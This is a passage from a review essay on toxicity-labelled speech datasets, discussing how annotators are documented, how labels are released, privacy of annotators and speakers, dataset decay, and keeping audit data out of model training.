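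Part of that imbalance may arise because Luo and colleagues also chose their clips by text. They ran a text classifier on the transcripts of 770,000 clips and kept only the clips that scored above 0.75, discarding about 93% before anybody had listened to them. Researchers can use the dataset to study how tone adds to suspicious words, but they can learn little from it about how often people are abusive in polite language.

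The study by Luo and colleagues provides better evidence than MuTox that audio can reduce false positives. Again using SONAR, it found that a classifier did slightly better with transcripts (an F1 score of 57.5%) than with speech (54.0%). Combining the transcript with two other encoders that process the recording, one of them designed to detect emotion, gave the best result (64.2%). The published precision and recall imply that this combination wrongly flagged about 16% of harmless clips, compared with 22% for the transcript alone. It also found more of the toxic clips (63% against 59%), so it did not reduce false positives by missing more toxic clips. The dataset has no labels for group mentions, so we cannot tell whether harmless talk about groups was wrongly flagged less often.

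*Beyond Content* presents ToxiAlert-Bench, an English dataset in which 12,816 of the 32,561 clips are synthetic. These were generated to provide enough examples of toxicity carried by voice alone. GPT-4o wrote sentences with harmless wording, and a speech synthesiser read them in the voices of characters likely to sound sarcastic, frightening or sexual. This avoids selecting clips by their text, but acted voices may be easier to recognise than real contempt. The dataset also counts sarcasm and horror as toxic, which many people would not, so a clip that is harmless in MuTox could be toxic here.

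*The Punjabi Geet Toxicity Dataset (PGT-FG)* (Kaur, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) divides songs into 2,396 segments of about 30 seconds, 705 of them toxic. Its "mode" label records whether the harmful meaning of the lyrics is explicit (567 segments), implicit (106) or mixed (32). The label does not describe how the singer performs them, so this is not a third dataset of this kind, although the label's name can easily suggest that it is. The annotators worked from the transcript and the video, and considered the audio "when necessary", which is close to the opposite of "speech first".

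### Audio models and tone

Language models that accept audio could in principle judge words and tone together. *Beyond Content* tested whether three of them could tell when the voice made a clip toxic. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an F1 score of 19.6%, Qwen2-Audio 3.8% and GPT-4o Audio 0.3%, compared with 83.3% for a smaller network trained on the dataset. GPT-4o Audio was still correct on 71.5% of clips. About 28% of the clips have toxicity in the voice, so the model seems to have answered "no" almost every time.

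The trained network had the advantage of learning from clips made in the same way as the test clips. On DeToxy-B, an older dataset of real speech, its balanced accuracy was only three percentage points higher than GPT-4o Audio's (72.3% against 69.2%). The published figures also imply that it wrongly flagged about 36% of the harmless clips, compared with 10% for GPT-4o Audio. DeToxy-B's labels are based only on the words, so some of those flags may have been reasonable responses to tone. Even so, a developer who trains a classifier to detect hostile voices should check that it doesn't also flag harmless ones.

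Ivry and Watanabe tested six audio models and found no general benefit from audio. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the same sensitivity with audio as with perfect transcripts (0.08) and slightly lower sensitivity when given both. Qwen2.5-Omni was more sensitive with audio but ranked the severity of unsafe turns poorly. Developers have since replaced several of these models, so the scores are a poor guide to the newest models' abilities.

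Tests on newer models and real material are more encouraging. In *What Does the Model See?* (2026), removing the soundtrack from videos lowered the F1 score for detecting hate by 0.10 to 0.21 for every model tested. Soundtracks carry words as well as tone, so much of the loss may come from missing speech. The study also found that Gemma models transcribed English well but almost never reported music when asked whether a clip contained any, so a model that processes speech may still miss other sounds.

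*From Failure Taxonomy to Intervention* (2026) compared audio with transcripts more directly, using data from a live-streaming platform. Replacing the transcript with the recording raised PR-AUC, which summarises precision across all levels of recall, by 0.041 for one set of rules and 0.003 for another. Further training on the task raised PR-AUC more. Audio therefore seems to help when the harm depends on how people speak and when developers train the model to use audio, but none of these experiments measures false positives on group mentions.

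### Clip length and the cost of correction

Many MuTox clips are so short that they begin or end mid-sentence. Bell and colleagues allowed annotators to fill in a cut-off word if it was obvious, but they think the short clips still led to too many "Cannot say" labels. Their interface let annotators give a reason for a decision, such as "Unclear audio" or "Clip too short". If annotators had to give a reason for every "Cannot say", a team could tell which clips to replace with longer ones.

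Longer clips have a drawback too. One violent line can make a whole 30-second song segment toxic, and the label doesn't show which part a classifier should have flagged. A compromise would be to label a short clip but let annotators play the seconds before and after it. The dataset should then include that context, because otherwise a classifier has to match labels that depend on audio it never received.

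The published figures don't isolate the time spent correcting transcripts. MuTox annotators spent 30 to 45 seconds per sample, but that included labelling toxicity and groups. For ToxicTone, 11 people spent about 900 hours giving each clip at least four toxicity judgements, or roughly 16 seconds per judgement. A team could save time by having one person correct each transcript and another check it, instead of having three people do the same work. If that still takes too long, the team could correct the transcripts of all clips that mention a group and of a random sample of the rest.

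Datasets that mark the exact words that are toxic need accurate transcripts, because annotators cannot mark a word that the speech recogniser left out. *ViToSA* (Do, Huynh and Nguyen, 2025) therefore provides human-annotated transcripts for 11,000 Vietnamese clips.

Dataset builders who correct transcripts should also keep the uncorrected versions. A cascaded system classifies the recogniser's output, errors included, so an audit that uses only corrected text would make the system look better than it is, while one that uses only uncorrected text can't separate the recogniser's mistakes from the classifier's. It also helps to record the recogniser and version used for each transcript, because a later one will make different mistakes. An auditor can then replace the ASR text without repeating the human work.

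## Documenting who labelled the data and how

Many details, such as the version of a speech recogniser, can explain an odd label, but users can't work them out from the labels alone. If annotators marked a harmless sentence about Muslims as toxic, they may have followed a bad rule, misunderstood a dialect or clicked the wrong button. A user who has only the label can't tell which of these happened, and so can't estimate how many other labels have the same fault.

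A record that answers such questions needs at least these details:

| Detail | What a reader can check with it |
|---|---|
| Definition and full guidelines, with dated changes | Whether a label follows the rules in force at the time |
| Screenshots of the interface | What annotators saw, and in what order |
| Recruitment, training and pay | Whether annotators had the knowledge and time to do the task well |
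| Languages, dialects and backgrounds | Whether they were likely to know the slang, and whose standards they applied |
| Who labelled which samples | Whether one person's habits shaped the labels for a whole group |
| Agreement before discussion | How hard the task was |
| How the team settled disputes, and how many labels changed | How much the final labels depend on the discussion |

Agreement after discussion is a poor substitute for agreement before it, because annotators who talk until they all agree will end up near 100% however hard the samples were to label.

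### What Perspective API's users could not find out

Researchers relied on Perspective API's toxicity scores for years, although they had few details about who labelled the underlying data and how. Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers for *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* and found that 140 used Perspective as a measuring instrument, for example to compare language models or track abuse in online debates. Jigsaw attributes the service's closure at the end of 2026 to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool, and offers no direct help with moving to another service.

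Jigsaw did not document who the annotators were, where the data came from or how the labelling worked. Researchers have shown that Perspective over-flags African American English. Outsiders cannot tell whether this comes from the annotators, their instructions or the texts they saw, and each cause would need a different remedy.

The labels also diverged from Jigsaw's published definition, which counts a rude or unreasonable comment as toxic only if it is likely to drive people out of a discussion. The annotation scheme required only one of these conditions. A crude greeting between old friends is toxic under the scheme but not under the definition, because it is rude but unlikely to drive anyone away. An auditor who relied on the definition would count a flag on that greeting as a false positive, even though the classifier had learned from its training labels to flag such comments.

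Jigsaw retrained Perspective without providing version numbers or a list of changes. Hartmann and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which other researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a set of text openings for testing language models. About 10,000 openings that had counted as toxic no longer did, and 232 that had not counted as toxic now did, which cut the number of toxic openings by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models in HELM, a widely used benchmark. Anyone who compared a new model with an older published score may have been measuring the change in Perspective. Users also couldn't learn from the documentation that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, so an insult at the end of a long comment had no effect on the score.

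Jigsaw published more about its tool than most competitors did, including its own tests for bias. As Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge, that openness is partly why critics know so much about Perspective's faults. They propose ten requirements for a replacement:

| Requirement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Give every release a version that researchers can cite |
| Validity | State what the tool measures and where it stops applying |
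| Contextuality | Let the tool take account of the speaker, the target and the earlier conversation |
| Uncertainty | Make the score reflect how far people agree |
| Multilinguality | Test each language and report its results separately |
| Independence | Keep the tool open-source, outside any one company's control and separate from what it evaluates |
| Transparency | Open the model, training data and annotation scheme to audit, including annotators' demographics |
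| Legitimacy | Define toxicity with the communities affected, and preserve their disagreements |
| Accountability | Have independent auditors test the tool continuously, and publish the findings and fixes |
| Sustainability | Spread the funding so that one funder's exit cannot end the service |

The list of requirements comes from one tool's failures, and Hartmann and colleagues have not tested it on a new system. Several of the requirements would take years and a lasting budget, but a small team could meet the ones about versions, scope and annotation with little time or money. Contributors to EleutherAI's evaluation software, which many researchers use to test language models, raise a task's version number after any change that affects results, and record the date and a description. A dataset maker could do the same whenever a guideline changes.

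Before Perspective closed, Hartmann and colleagues saved its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. They also asked Jigsaw to release the annotation guidelines and the model versions for each language. The saved scores let researchers compare a new tool with Perspective, but without the guidelines they can't explain why Perspective scored a text as it did.

### Three documentation standards

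Dataset makers can use three existing standards to document much of who labelled the data and how, though the standards differ in what they cover about annotators.

| Standard | Designed for | Details about annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Data statements | Language data | Age, gender, ethnicity, native language, socioeconomic status and relevant training |
| Datasheets | Datasets of any kind | Who did the work and how much they earned |
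| CrowdWorkSheets | Labels from crowd workers | How the makers chose, instructed and paid them, and how their answers became labels |

Bender and Friedman proposed in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (2018) that makers of language datasets describe the people behind the data, so that developers would notice when they were about to use data from one population on another. The summary *Data Statements for NLP* lists the annotator details in the table. Makers who follow the *datastatement template* also describe the people who wrote the guidelines. This addition is sensible because annotators who follow a fixed standard apply the guideline writers' judgement more than their own. The current version, in McMillan-Major and Bender's *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements* (2024), adds sections on limitations, ethical review and maintenance,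 among others.

Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) based the format in *Datasheets for Datasets* on the sheets that come with every electronic component and describe its properties and recommended uses. Their questions cover everything from why a dataset was made to how it is maintained. Because the questions have to suit photographs and medical records as well as comments, those about data collection cover the workers' pay but not their backgrounds. Gebru and colleagues want dataset makers to read the questions before collecting any data, and they oppose automating the answers because the questions are also meant to make people reconsider their plans.

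*CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) lists 25 questions about annotation. Dataset makers give the exact instructions, explain how they tested the wording, name any perspectives they favoured or screened out, and describe the risks to annotators. They also report whether they analysed disagreements and whether annotators can withdraw their data later. These questions fit toxicity labels best, but none covers changes to the instructions during annotation, which matter a lot for a team that revises its rules as it goes.

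Díaz and colleagues illustrate the answers with an invented project to label 20,000 tweets. Its definition of toxicity is "rude, disrespectful or otherwise likely to make someone leave a discussion". This could mean that any rude tweet is toxic, or only one likely to drive people away. The same ambiguity made Perspective's labels differ from its definition. A paraphrase of the instructions would hide the ambiguity, so dataset makers should publish the exact text.

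### The MuTox re-annotation as a record

Bell and colleagues followed none of these standards by name, but their appendices contain much of what the standards require. They reproduce the main parts of the toxicity definition, the rules and examples for group mentions, and screenshots of the interface. They also describe the six annotators:

| Detail | What the paper gives |
|---|---|
| Age | Mean of 32.2 years, standard deviation of 6.4 |
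| Gender | Three male, two female, one nonbinary |
| Ethnicity | White, White/Hispanic, Hispanic or Middle Eastern |
| Location | France, the United Kingdom or the United States |
| English | Two American speakers, one British |
| Spanish | One speaker each of Cuban, European and Rioplatense Spanish (the variety of the area around Buenos Aires and Montevideo) |

No annotator identified as Black, which is relevant to the clip with the possibly reclaimed slur. The three varieties of Spanish are also relevant, because a word that is harmless in Madrid can be vulgar in Buenos Aires. Apart from the language varieties, the figures cover all six annotators together, so a reader can't tell whether the three who decided every English label were all men. The paper also doesn't give the annotators' religion, which would help for a dataset with so many sermons and Bible readings. With only six people,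 though, more detail would make individuals easier to identify.

Bell and colleagues list five refinements to the guidelines, four about groups and one about descriptions of violence. Without dates for these changes, readers can't tell which samples the annotators first labelled under the older rules. The list also omits the outcome of the long discussions about whether religious figures have a gender, so someone counting mentions of men won't know whether to include a clip about God.

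The paper does not mention pay, ethical review or support for the annotators, and the only preparation it describes is the 20-sample pilot. A sentence about pay would be useful even though the annotators are also the authors, because a salaried researcher who will publish the results has different reasons to be careful, and faces different pressures, than a worker who earns a few cents per clip.

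*ToxiREX* describes individual annotators more fully. It gives each of its 17 annotators a code and a row in a table, with their position or degree programme and their experience of toxic language. Two had often been targets of it and 11 never had. The codes show who worked on which language, so readers can see that the Spanish and Turkish teams each included one person who had often been a target and the Dutch team had none. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of datasets that keep individual judgements, lists datasets with even more detail about annotators. IndoToxic2024, an Indonesian dataset, records their religion, disability and vote for president.

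### What dataset makers usually report

Most toxicity datasets are less thoroughly documented than MuTox. Of the 135 hate speech datasets that Wang and colleagues surveyed, 78 have no information about annotators' demographics, 69 have no clear account of quality checks, and 23 do not define what the annotators were looking for. Dataset makers who describe their annotators mostly give age, gender and language. Only seven datasets include information about annotators' earlier experience of the subject, social media or online abuse, and only three include their politics. Twenty-four teams held meetings to moderate the labels, but only 10 mention refining their guidelines as a result.

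Bensalem, Rosso and Zitouni (2023), in *Toxic language detection*, found similar gaps in 54 Arabic datasets. The makers of 11 published their guidelines, and another seven described the instructions in detail. Only 21 reported any step to ensure accurate manual labels, and 15 gave no figure for agreement. Almost 60% of the papers do not mention whether the annotators knew the dialects in the data. Offensive words differ between Arabic dialects, so an annotator from Morocco may miss an insult from Iraq. Without information about the annotators' dialects, users of these datasets cannot estimate how often that happened.

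The largest survey, *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), covers language research in general. It includes 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published from 2018 to 2025.

| Detail | Share of tasks for which authors report it |
|---|---|
| How they recruited annotators | 90.4% |
| Annotators' expertise | 86.5% |
| Number of samples | 86.0% |
| Guidelines, released in full or in part | 34.1% |
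| Annotators' language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Annotators' training | 18.7% |

Authors usually report how much annotation was done and who did it, but often omit the details readers need to judge its quality. Reporting was no better overall in papers on subjective matters such as hate speech. Authors also reported less about human ratings of a model's output than about annotation used to build a dataset, even though those ratings often support a paper's main claim.

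A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, extracted these figures from the papers. On a test set of 41 papers it matched the agreed human answers about as well as human readers matched one another (an alpha of 0.61 against 0.59), so the totals are probably sound even if some papers are misclassified. The true rates may be lower, because the team searched for papers that mention annotation in their titles or abstracts, and such papers may describe it more carefully. A missing detail doesn't prove bad practice, since researchers may have trained their annotators thoroughly without reporting it.

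### Pay and welfare

Dataset creators report least about how they treated the annotators. In the Arabic review, five papers state that annotators were paid and two mention emotional support. Wang and colleagues found that nine papers discussed well-being and 14 mentioned ethics approval or exemption. *HatePRISM* (2025) includes therapy for annotators in its list of things to check in a dataset's paper.

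Annotators deserve decent treatment for its own sake, but their conditions can also affect the labels. Díaz and colleagues cite surveys from before 2022 in which crowd workers earned a median of roughly $2 an hour. In another study, counting unpaid time such as searching for tasks lowered the median from $3.76 to $2.83. In one survey, 94% of workers had done work that was rejected or not paid for, often because the instructions were unclear. Workers in that position have a reason to guess which answer the client wants. If the client wanted the workers' own opinions, the labels will show less disagreement than exists, and readers who don't know the terms of payment would not suspect it.

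Distress could distort labels too. If the annotators most upset by the material leave partway through, those who remain may be more tolerant of abuse, and the later labels will be more lenient. A record should therefore state how many annotators dropped out, what warnings the team gave, the daily limit on exposure, and whether annotators could stop without losing pay. Wang and colleagues found teams that let annotators leave at any time, offered mental health support or held regular check-ins, so these measures are practical.

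The paper on the MuTox re-annotation opens with a content warning for readers but mentions no precautions for the annotators, who listened to the clips for hours. The annotators were also authors, so they could probably set their own pace, which hired annotators often can't.

### Whether documentation is worth the effort

Documentation takes dataset makers little extra time if they write things down as they work, since they already know the details, though some object to the time it takes and say that few people read it. Others need much longer to reconstruct those details. Kunilovskaya and colleagues estimate that reading their 41 test papers and settling disagreements about them cost €6,300 in staff time, or about €150 a paper. Before they conferred, two readers of the same paper gave the same answer only 79% of the time.

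There is better evidence that users ignore documentation. Jigsaw published a definition of toxicity and advice on thresholds, yet Hartmann and colleagues found researchers who used its toxicity score to measure hate speech or political incivility without mentioning that these differ from toxicity. In one test on tweets by members of the US Congress, the score was a poor substitute for human judgements of incivility, with an F1 score of at most 0.33 at any threshold.

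Requiring authors to think about documentation has had no clear effect either. In 2022, the Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the field's main conferences, introduced a checklist with questions about annotators' recruitment, pay and exposure to risk. Kunilovskaya and colleagues scored each annotation task by the share of relevant details that its authors reported. The average score had been rising since 2018. It rose slightly more in 2022 and then more slowly, but they found no evidence of a substantial immediate improvement. They had no comparison group, so they can't tell what would have happened without the checklist, and a similar one at another conference in 2021 may already have changed habits. Authors can also answer a checklist without adding the details to their paper.

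These findings cover what authors write and how some researchers used one tool, but not whether people choose datasets differently after reading a datasheet, so the benefit for ordinary users is uncertain. The benefit for critics is clearer. Because part of Perspective's annotation scheme was public, outsiders discovered that its labels did not match its definition, and a reader who finds such a fault can warn everyone else.

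Dataset makers can also use the short form of a data statement, which summarises the long form, to reach people who won't read an appendix. For a toxicity dataset, one paragraph could cover the definition of toxicity, who the annotators were, how often they agreed before discussion, and the uses for which the labels are unsuitable.

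## Releasing the labels

What users can do with a dataset depends on which labels its makers publish, as well as on how well they document the annotation process. A team that collected three answers per sample may publish only the winning one, and outsiders cannot then recover the other two. Makers may also withhold material because a full release can expose annotators and speakers or make the dataset unreliable as a test.

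### Four levels of release

Prabhakaran and colleagues distinguish four levels of release. Suppose annotators A, B and C answered "Yes", "Yes" and "No" when asked whether a comment about Muslims is toxic.

| Level | Published record | What a user can work out | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| One aggregated label | "Yes" | Whether a classifier matches the majority | That anybody disagreed |
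| Distribution of votes | 67% "Yes" | The label under a stricter or looser rule | Whether the same person often dissents |
| Anonymous annotator-level labels | A: Yes, B: Yes, C: No | How often C dissents, and the results without C | Whether C is Muslim |
| The same, with backgrounds | C is Muslim, A and B are not | Separate labels for insiders and outsiders | Why C answered "No" |

If a classifier flags this comment, the flag is correct under majority rule but a false positive if all three annotators must object. A user who has only the aggregated label cannot try the second rule. Dataset makers who publish the share of annotators who objected should also publish the total number of votes, because 67% could mean two of three or six of nine. With the counts, a user can calculate Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa that needs only the number of annotators who chose each label.

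Prabhakaran and colleagues say that most dataset makers publish only aggregated labels. They urge makers to release each annotator's labels, preferably anonymously, as Jigsaw did for Civil Comments, and to include annotators' backgrounds only if they can do so responsibly. Luo and colleagues promise annotator-level labels for ToxicTone, where four people judged each clip and a fifth broke ties. Without those labels, a user can't tell whether the annotators agreed 4–0 or split 3–2.

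Releasing each annotator's labels instead of one final label per sample matters less when few samples have more than one annotator. In the Punjabi song dataset by Kaur and colleagues, one person labelled each of 2,238 segments and four people labelled each of the other 158. The public version has one final record per segment. Publishing all the answers for the shared segments would add only 474 records and let users recalculate the agreement figure.

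None of the four levels covers discussions between annotators. A team that discusses its labels would also need to publish each annotator's answer before the discussion, who objected to the majority label, and the final decision.

### What the MuTox re-annotation made public

Bell and colleagues say that their annotations are public and give a short link to them. The paper does not list the file's columns, so readers cannot tell whether it contains only the final labels or also the individual votes, the Stage 2 flags and the corrected transcripts. With the votes, users could calculate agreement properly, and with the flags as well, they could count how many labels the discussions changed. With the corrected transcripts, others could repeat the experiment on recognition errors. The paper also does not name a licence, which may make companies hesitate to use the labels.

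According to the copy of its documentation on DagsHub, the original MuTox file has an MIT licence, which allows almost any use, including commercial use. Each row has one final toxicity label, the ASR transcript and the scores of several classifiers, but no individual votes. A numeric column has 1 for "Yes" and 0 for every other answer, so "Cannot say" would become "not toxic". Converting the new labels the same way would mark all 48 ambiguous clips as not toxic.

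Each row of the file has the web address of a recording and the clip's start and end times in milliseconds. The file does not include the audio, so users can get a clip only while the host keeps the recording online. Neither MuTox paper reports how many of the addresses still work.

A link that still works can also lead to the wrong audio. One clip that Bell and colleagues print starts about 39 minutes into a recording and lasts 2.7 seconds, judging by the times in its identifier. If a podcast host later inserted a 30-second advertisement near the beginning, the same times would yield a different sentence, and the old label would be attached to it. SeamlessAlign, the web-crawled collection that supplied many MuTox clips, added each recording's expected length to its files in September 2023, according to its documentation on DagsHub, so a user can compare that with the length of the downloaded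 file. The MuTox file has no such column, but a user can check the audio against the transcript.

If a recording disappears, developers can still test a cascaded system on the stored transcript, but they can't test a classifier that needs the audio. The purpose of the re-annotation was to compare the two, and each lost recording makes that comparison harder to repeat.

### What others can do with open labels

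The main argument for openness is that outsiders find things the makers did not look for. Prabhakaran and colleagues could study outvoted annotators only because three other teams had published each annotator's labels. Reyero Lobo and colleagues could search both the text and the labels of Civil Comments, so they found mentions of groups that the labels had missed.

Open data can also outlast a tool. Hartmann and colleagues could save Perspective API's scores before its closure because they had access to the texts. They recommend storing the scores with the date of each query, the threshold and, where known, the model version.

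Openness matters more in this field because the companies with the most data share little of it. *Directions in Abusive Language Training Data* (Vidgen and Derczynski, 2020) cites earlier research that attributes this to worries about privacy, ethics and public relations. Vidgen and Derczynski set up an online catalogue of the available datasets to make them easier to find.

### Annotators and their privacy

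Replacing names with codes does little to hide annotators' identities when the team is small and its members are known. The six MuTox annotators, for example, are all named authors of the paper. If the file listed their votes under codes, a colleague who recognised one person's answer on a single clip could look up that person's answers on about 950 others. A critic could then single out a researcher for labelling a racist remark harmless, even if the label was a mistake that the review corrected.

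Publishing annotators' backgrounds alongside their labels can make individuals identifiable, even in a large crowd. Of the 1,481 annotators in the sentiment dataset that Prabhakaran and colleagues analysed, two were Middle Eastern, four were Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, and one was nonbinary. Anyone who knew that a nonbinary acquaintance had taken part could find all of that person's answers.

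Dataset makers usually keep annotators from being identified by merging small background categories or leaving them out, but this removes the minority views that are the main reason for publishing backgrounds. They can also give each annotator a new code for every sample. Outsiders then cannot link one person's answers, but they also cannot find out whether the same person is always outvoted. A third option is to publish the votes openly and give the table of backgrounds only to researchers who agree not to identify anybody.

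For a team of six, the simplest approach is to ask the annotators before they start whether their individual labels and backgrounds can be published. If one of them objects, the team can publish vote counts for each sample and describe backgrounds only for the team as a whole, as Bell and colleagues did. Annotators still have less privacy from each other, because in a panel of three, an annotator who was outvoted can tell from the counts how the other two voted.

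### Speakers and their voices

Removing a name from a recording does not make the speaker anonymous, because friends and colleagues may recognize the voice. Mozilla's Common Voice, one of MuTox's sources, is a collection of donated speech. In *Common Voice Scripted Speech 24.0*, the data card for Mundang, a language of Chad and Cameroon, lists a scrambled user code for each clip along with the speaker's age, gender and accent. The code hides the account but links all of one person's clips, and in a small language community those details may be enough to identify someone.

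People who donate their voices know that others will use them, but the speakers in MuTox's web recordings probably never learned that an annotator had labelled their speech toxic. Publishing a web address instead of the audio does not hide their identities, because the address leads to the whole recording, which may well name the speaker.

Links have one advantage for speakers, who can stop new users of the dataset from getting a recording by persuading the host to delete it. Copies in a downloadable archive would keep circulating. Some of the broken links that frustrate researchers are therefore the result of speakers withdrawing their words, and a team that stores its own copies should give speakers another way to do that.

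Altering the voices would protect speakers better, but it could also remove the tone that made a clip toxic. A team could instead publish the numbers that an encoder such as SONAR computes from each clip. Developers could then test only classifiers built on that encoder, and someone might still be able to infer something about the speaker from the numbers.

### Misuse of abusive content

A collection of abuse sorted by target could help someone train a model to produce more abuse, or test which insults get past a filter. Hartmann and colleagues ask users not to train hateful text generators with their archive, and publish record identifiers and scores without the texts. They acknowledge that this only reduces the spread of abuse, because people may still be able to use an identifier to find the original text.

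For most toxicity datasets, the risk of misuse by malicious developers seems smaller than the risks to privacy. Abuse is easy to find online, so a few thousand more examples add little to what these developers can already collect. The risk is greater when a dataset contains new material, such as machine-written hate speech designed to get past classifiers, so a request form is easier to justify for those datasets.

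### Datasets that decay

Vidgen and Derczynski cite an earlier review that lists degradation, the decline of datasets over time, as one of three problems with dataset quality. Datasets that contain only links or post identifiers are especially prone to it, since users have to collect the content again and some of it will no longer be available.

Kaur and colleagues listed 620 songs on YouTube but had only 465 usable downloads before release, a loss of 25%. Dead links caused only part of this loss. The team also discarded playlists, failed downloads and videos with the wrong content. Their public dataset contains YouTube addresses, times and labels but no lyrics, so if a video disappears, its labels are useless to anyone without a copy.

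The losses can also bias an audit. Suppose a dataset lists 100 harmless posts about gay people, and a classifier wrongly flags 20 of them. The website's own filter makes similar mistakes and deletes 10 of those 20, but only 5 of the other 80. A researcher who collects the posts a year later finds 85, and the classifier flags 10 of them. The measured false positive rate has fallen from 20% to 11.8%, although the classifier is the same. This is most likely to happen with sites that remove posts automatically.

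The best remedy is to store the content with the labels, where the law and the sources allow it. Facebook AI's *Hateful Memes Challenge and dataset for research on harmful multimodal content* (2020) describes a hate speech dataset of more than 10,000 memes. The company licensed images from Getty Images so that researchers could use them. Few teams can afford such licensing, but others can deposit a copy with an archive that gives access to approved researchers. Anyone who relies on links should report which samples were still available and on what date.

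### Keeping audit data out of training

Public test labels can also end up in the training data of later models, because developers collect text from the web in bulk. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 10% of harmless samples that mention a group and 5% of other harmless samples. If it memorised the right answers for half of the test set, the measured rates fall to 5% and 2.5%. The gap shrinks from 5 points to 2.5, although the ratio is still 2. If it memorised the whole set, both rates are zero and neither the gap nor the ratio reveals the bias.

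It is unclear how often this has happened to toxicity datasets. The closest evidence concerns circular evaluation. Hartmann and colleagues report that researchers trained models on Perspective's scores and then used Perspective to grade them. Detoxify is a more direct case. Its training data includes Civil Comments, so its results on that dataset partly reflect memorization.

Bell and colleagues say that their group annotations are for auditing, not training. This is sensible, because the 973 English clips would add only 7% to MuTox's 13,617 English training clips, and a developer who trained on them would lose an independent test. Using the audit clips to choose a threshold or to pick the best-scoring version of a classifier also makes the test less independent, but more gradually.

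This mistake is easy to make with the original MuTox file, because the audit clips probably belong to its development split. The clips' transcripts and original toxicity labels were also public before the re-annotation. An auditor should therefore ask whether a classifier's developers used any part of MuTox beyond the training split.

Meta AI's *FACET* (2023), an image dataset for fairness tests, lists its intended uses as research and model evaluation. Such a statement helps careful developers but does not stop automatic collection. Dataset creators can also keep audit data in a separate file and put a long random string in it. Developers can then search their training data for the string, and a model that can complete it was probably trained on the file. Neither check works if somebody copies the samples without the string.

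### Four ways to give access

An open licence gives outsiders the most freedom. Hugging Face's *toxigen-annotations* (2024), for example, offers human labels for ToxiGen under the MIT licence. But once people have downloaded such a file, its makers cannot take it back.

Sharing a dataset on request lets its makers find out who wants it and why. *NewsCom-TOX*, a dataset of 4,359 comments on 21 news articles, is available to researchers on request, along with the full comment threads. Its makers can also supply the three annotators' individual labels. But the dataset's licence, CC BY-SA 4.0, lets recipients pass copies on and use them commercially, so the makers can't control who gets it after that. Answering requests also takes time, and demand can be high. Vidgen and Derczynski mention a 2019 competition on detecting online abuse in which 800 teams downloaded the training data.

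Dataset makers who cannot share the content can publish the labels alone, as Kaur and colleagues did. The fourth option is a private test set, for which developers submit predictions and the makers return only a score. Organisers of competitions such as the Hateful Memes Challenge commonly do this, at least until the contest ends. In a Mozilla speech recognition competition, teams received test audio without transcripts and uploaded the transcripts their systems produced. The published score for one task was an average over 21 languages, whereas a fairness audit would need a separate score for each group.

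Private labels can leak through the scores. If a developer changes the prediction for one sample from "not toxic" to "toxic" and the false positive rate rises, the developer learns that the sample is labelled "not toxic". Dataset makers should therefore limit the number of submissions and round the scores.

| Form of release | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open licence | ToxiGen annotations | Anyone can check and reuse the labels | Labels can enter training data |
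| Access on request | *NewsCom-TOX* | Makers can refuse or set conditions | Depends on somebody answering |
| Labels without content | Punjabi songs | Avoids copying protected material | Decays as sources disappear |
| Private test set | Hateful Memes Challenge | Developers cannot train on the labels | Outsiders cannot check the labels |

A team can combine these forms, for example by publishing most samples and keeping some private to detect memorisation. If a classifier does much better on the public part than on a private part drawn at random from the same data, it was probably trained on the public labels. However, keeping samples private makes estimates less precise for anyone who has only the public part. For a false positive rate of 10% measured on 40 harmless samples, keeping half of them private raises that margin of error from 9 to 13 percentage points. For a set as small as the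 MuTox re-annotation, publishing all the labels is probably more useful than keeping some private.

### Versions and corrections

Users will find wrong labels and need somewhere to report them. For a small dataset, a public issue page is enough. The "monster" clip, for which the paper by Bell and colleagues gives two different labels, is an obvious candidate for correction. For each correction, the makers should record the sample, the old and new labels, the reason and the date, then publish a new version and keep the old one available. If 40 harmless samples mention a group, correcting a single label can change the false positive rate for that group by 2.5 percentage points, so two audits are comparable only if they used the same version.

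Corrections can introduce bias. Developers mostly check samples where their classifier disagrees with the label, and have little reason to report a wrong label that matches the classifier's output. If the dataset's makers fix only what developers report, measured error rates will fall even when the classifiers have not improved. Whenever they review the reports, the makers can guard against this by also rechecking a random selection of the other samples without looking at any classifier's output.

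Someone also has to receive the reports. The link to the MuTox re-annotation is a redirect that its owner could change or switch off, whereas Kaur and colleagues put their labels on Zenodo, a public research archive that gives each deposit a permanent identifier. An archive preserves files but does not correct them, so a dataset needs a maintainer who can make corrections and hand the dataset on to a successor. In 2022, Meta transferred Dynabench, its platform for testing AI models, to the non-profit MLCommons.
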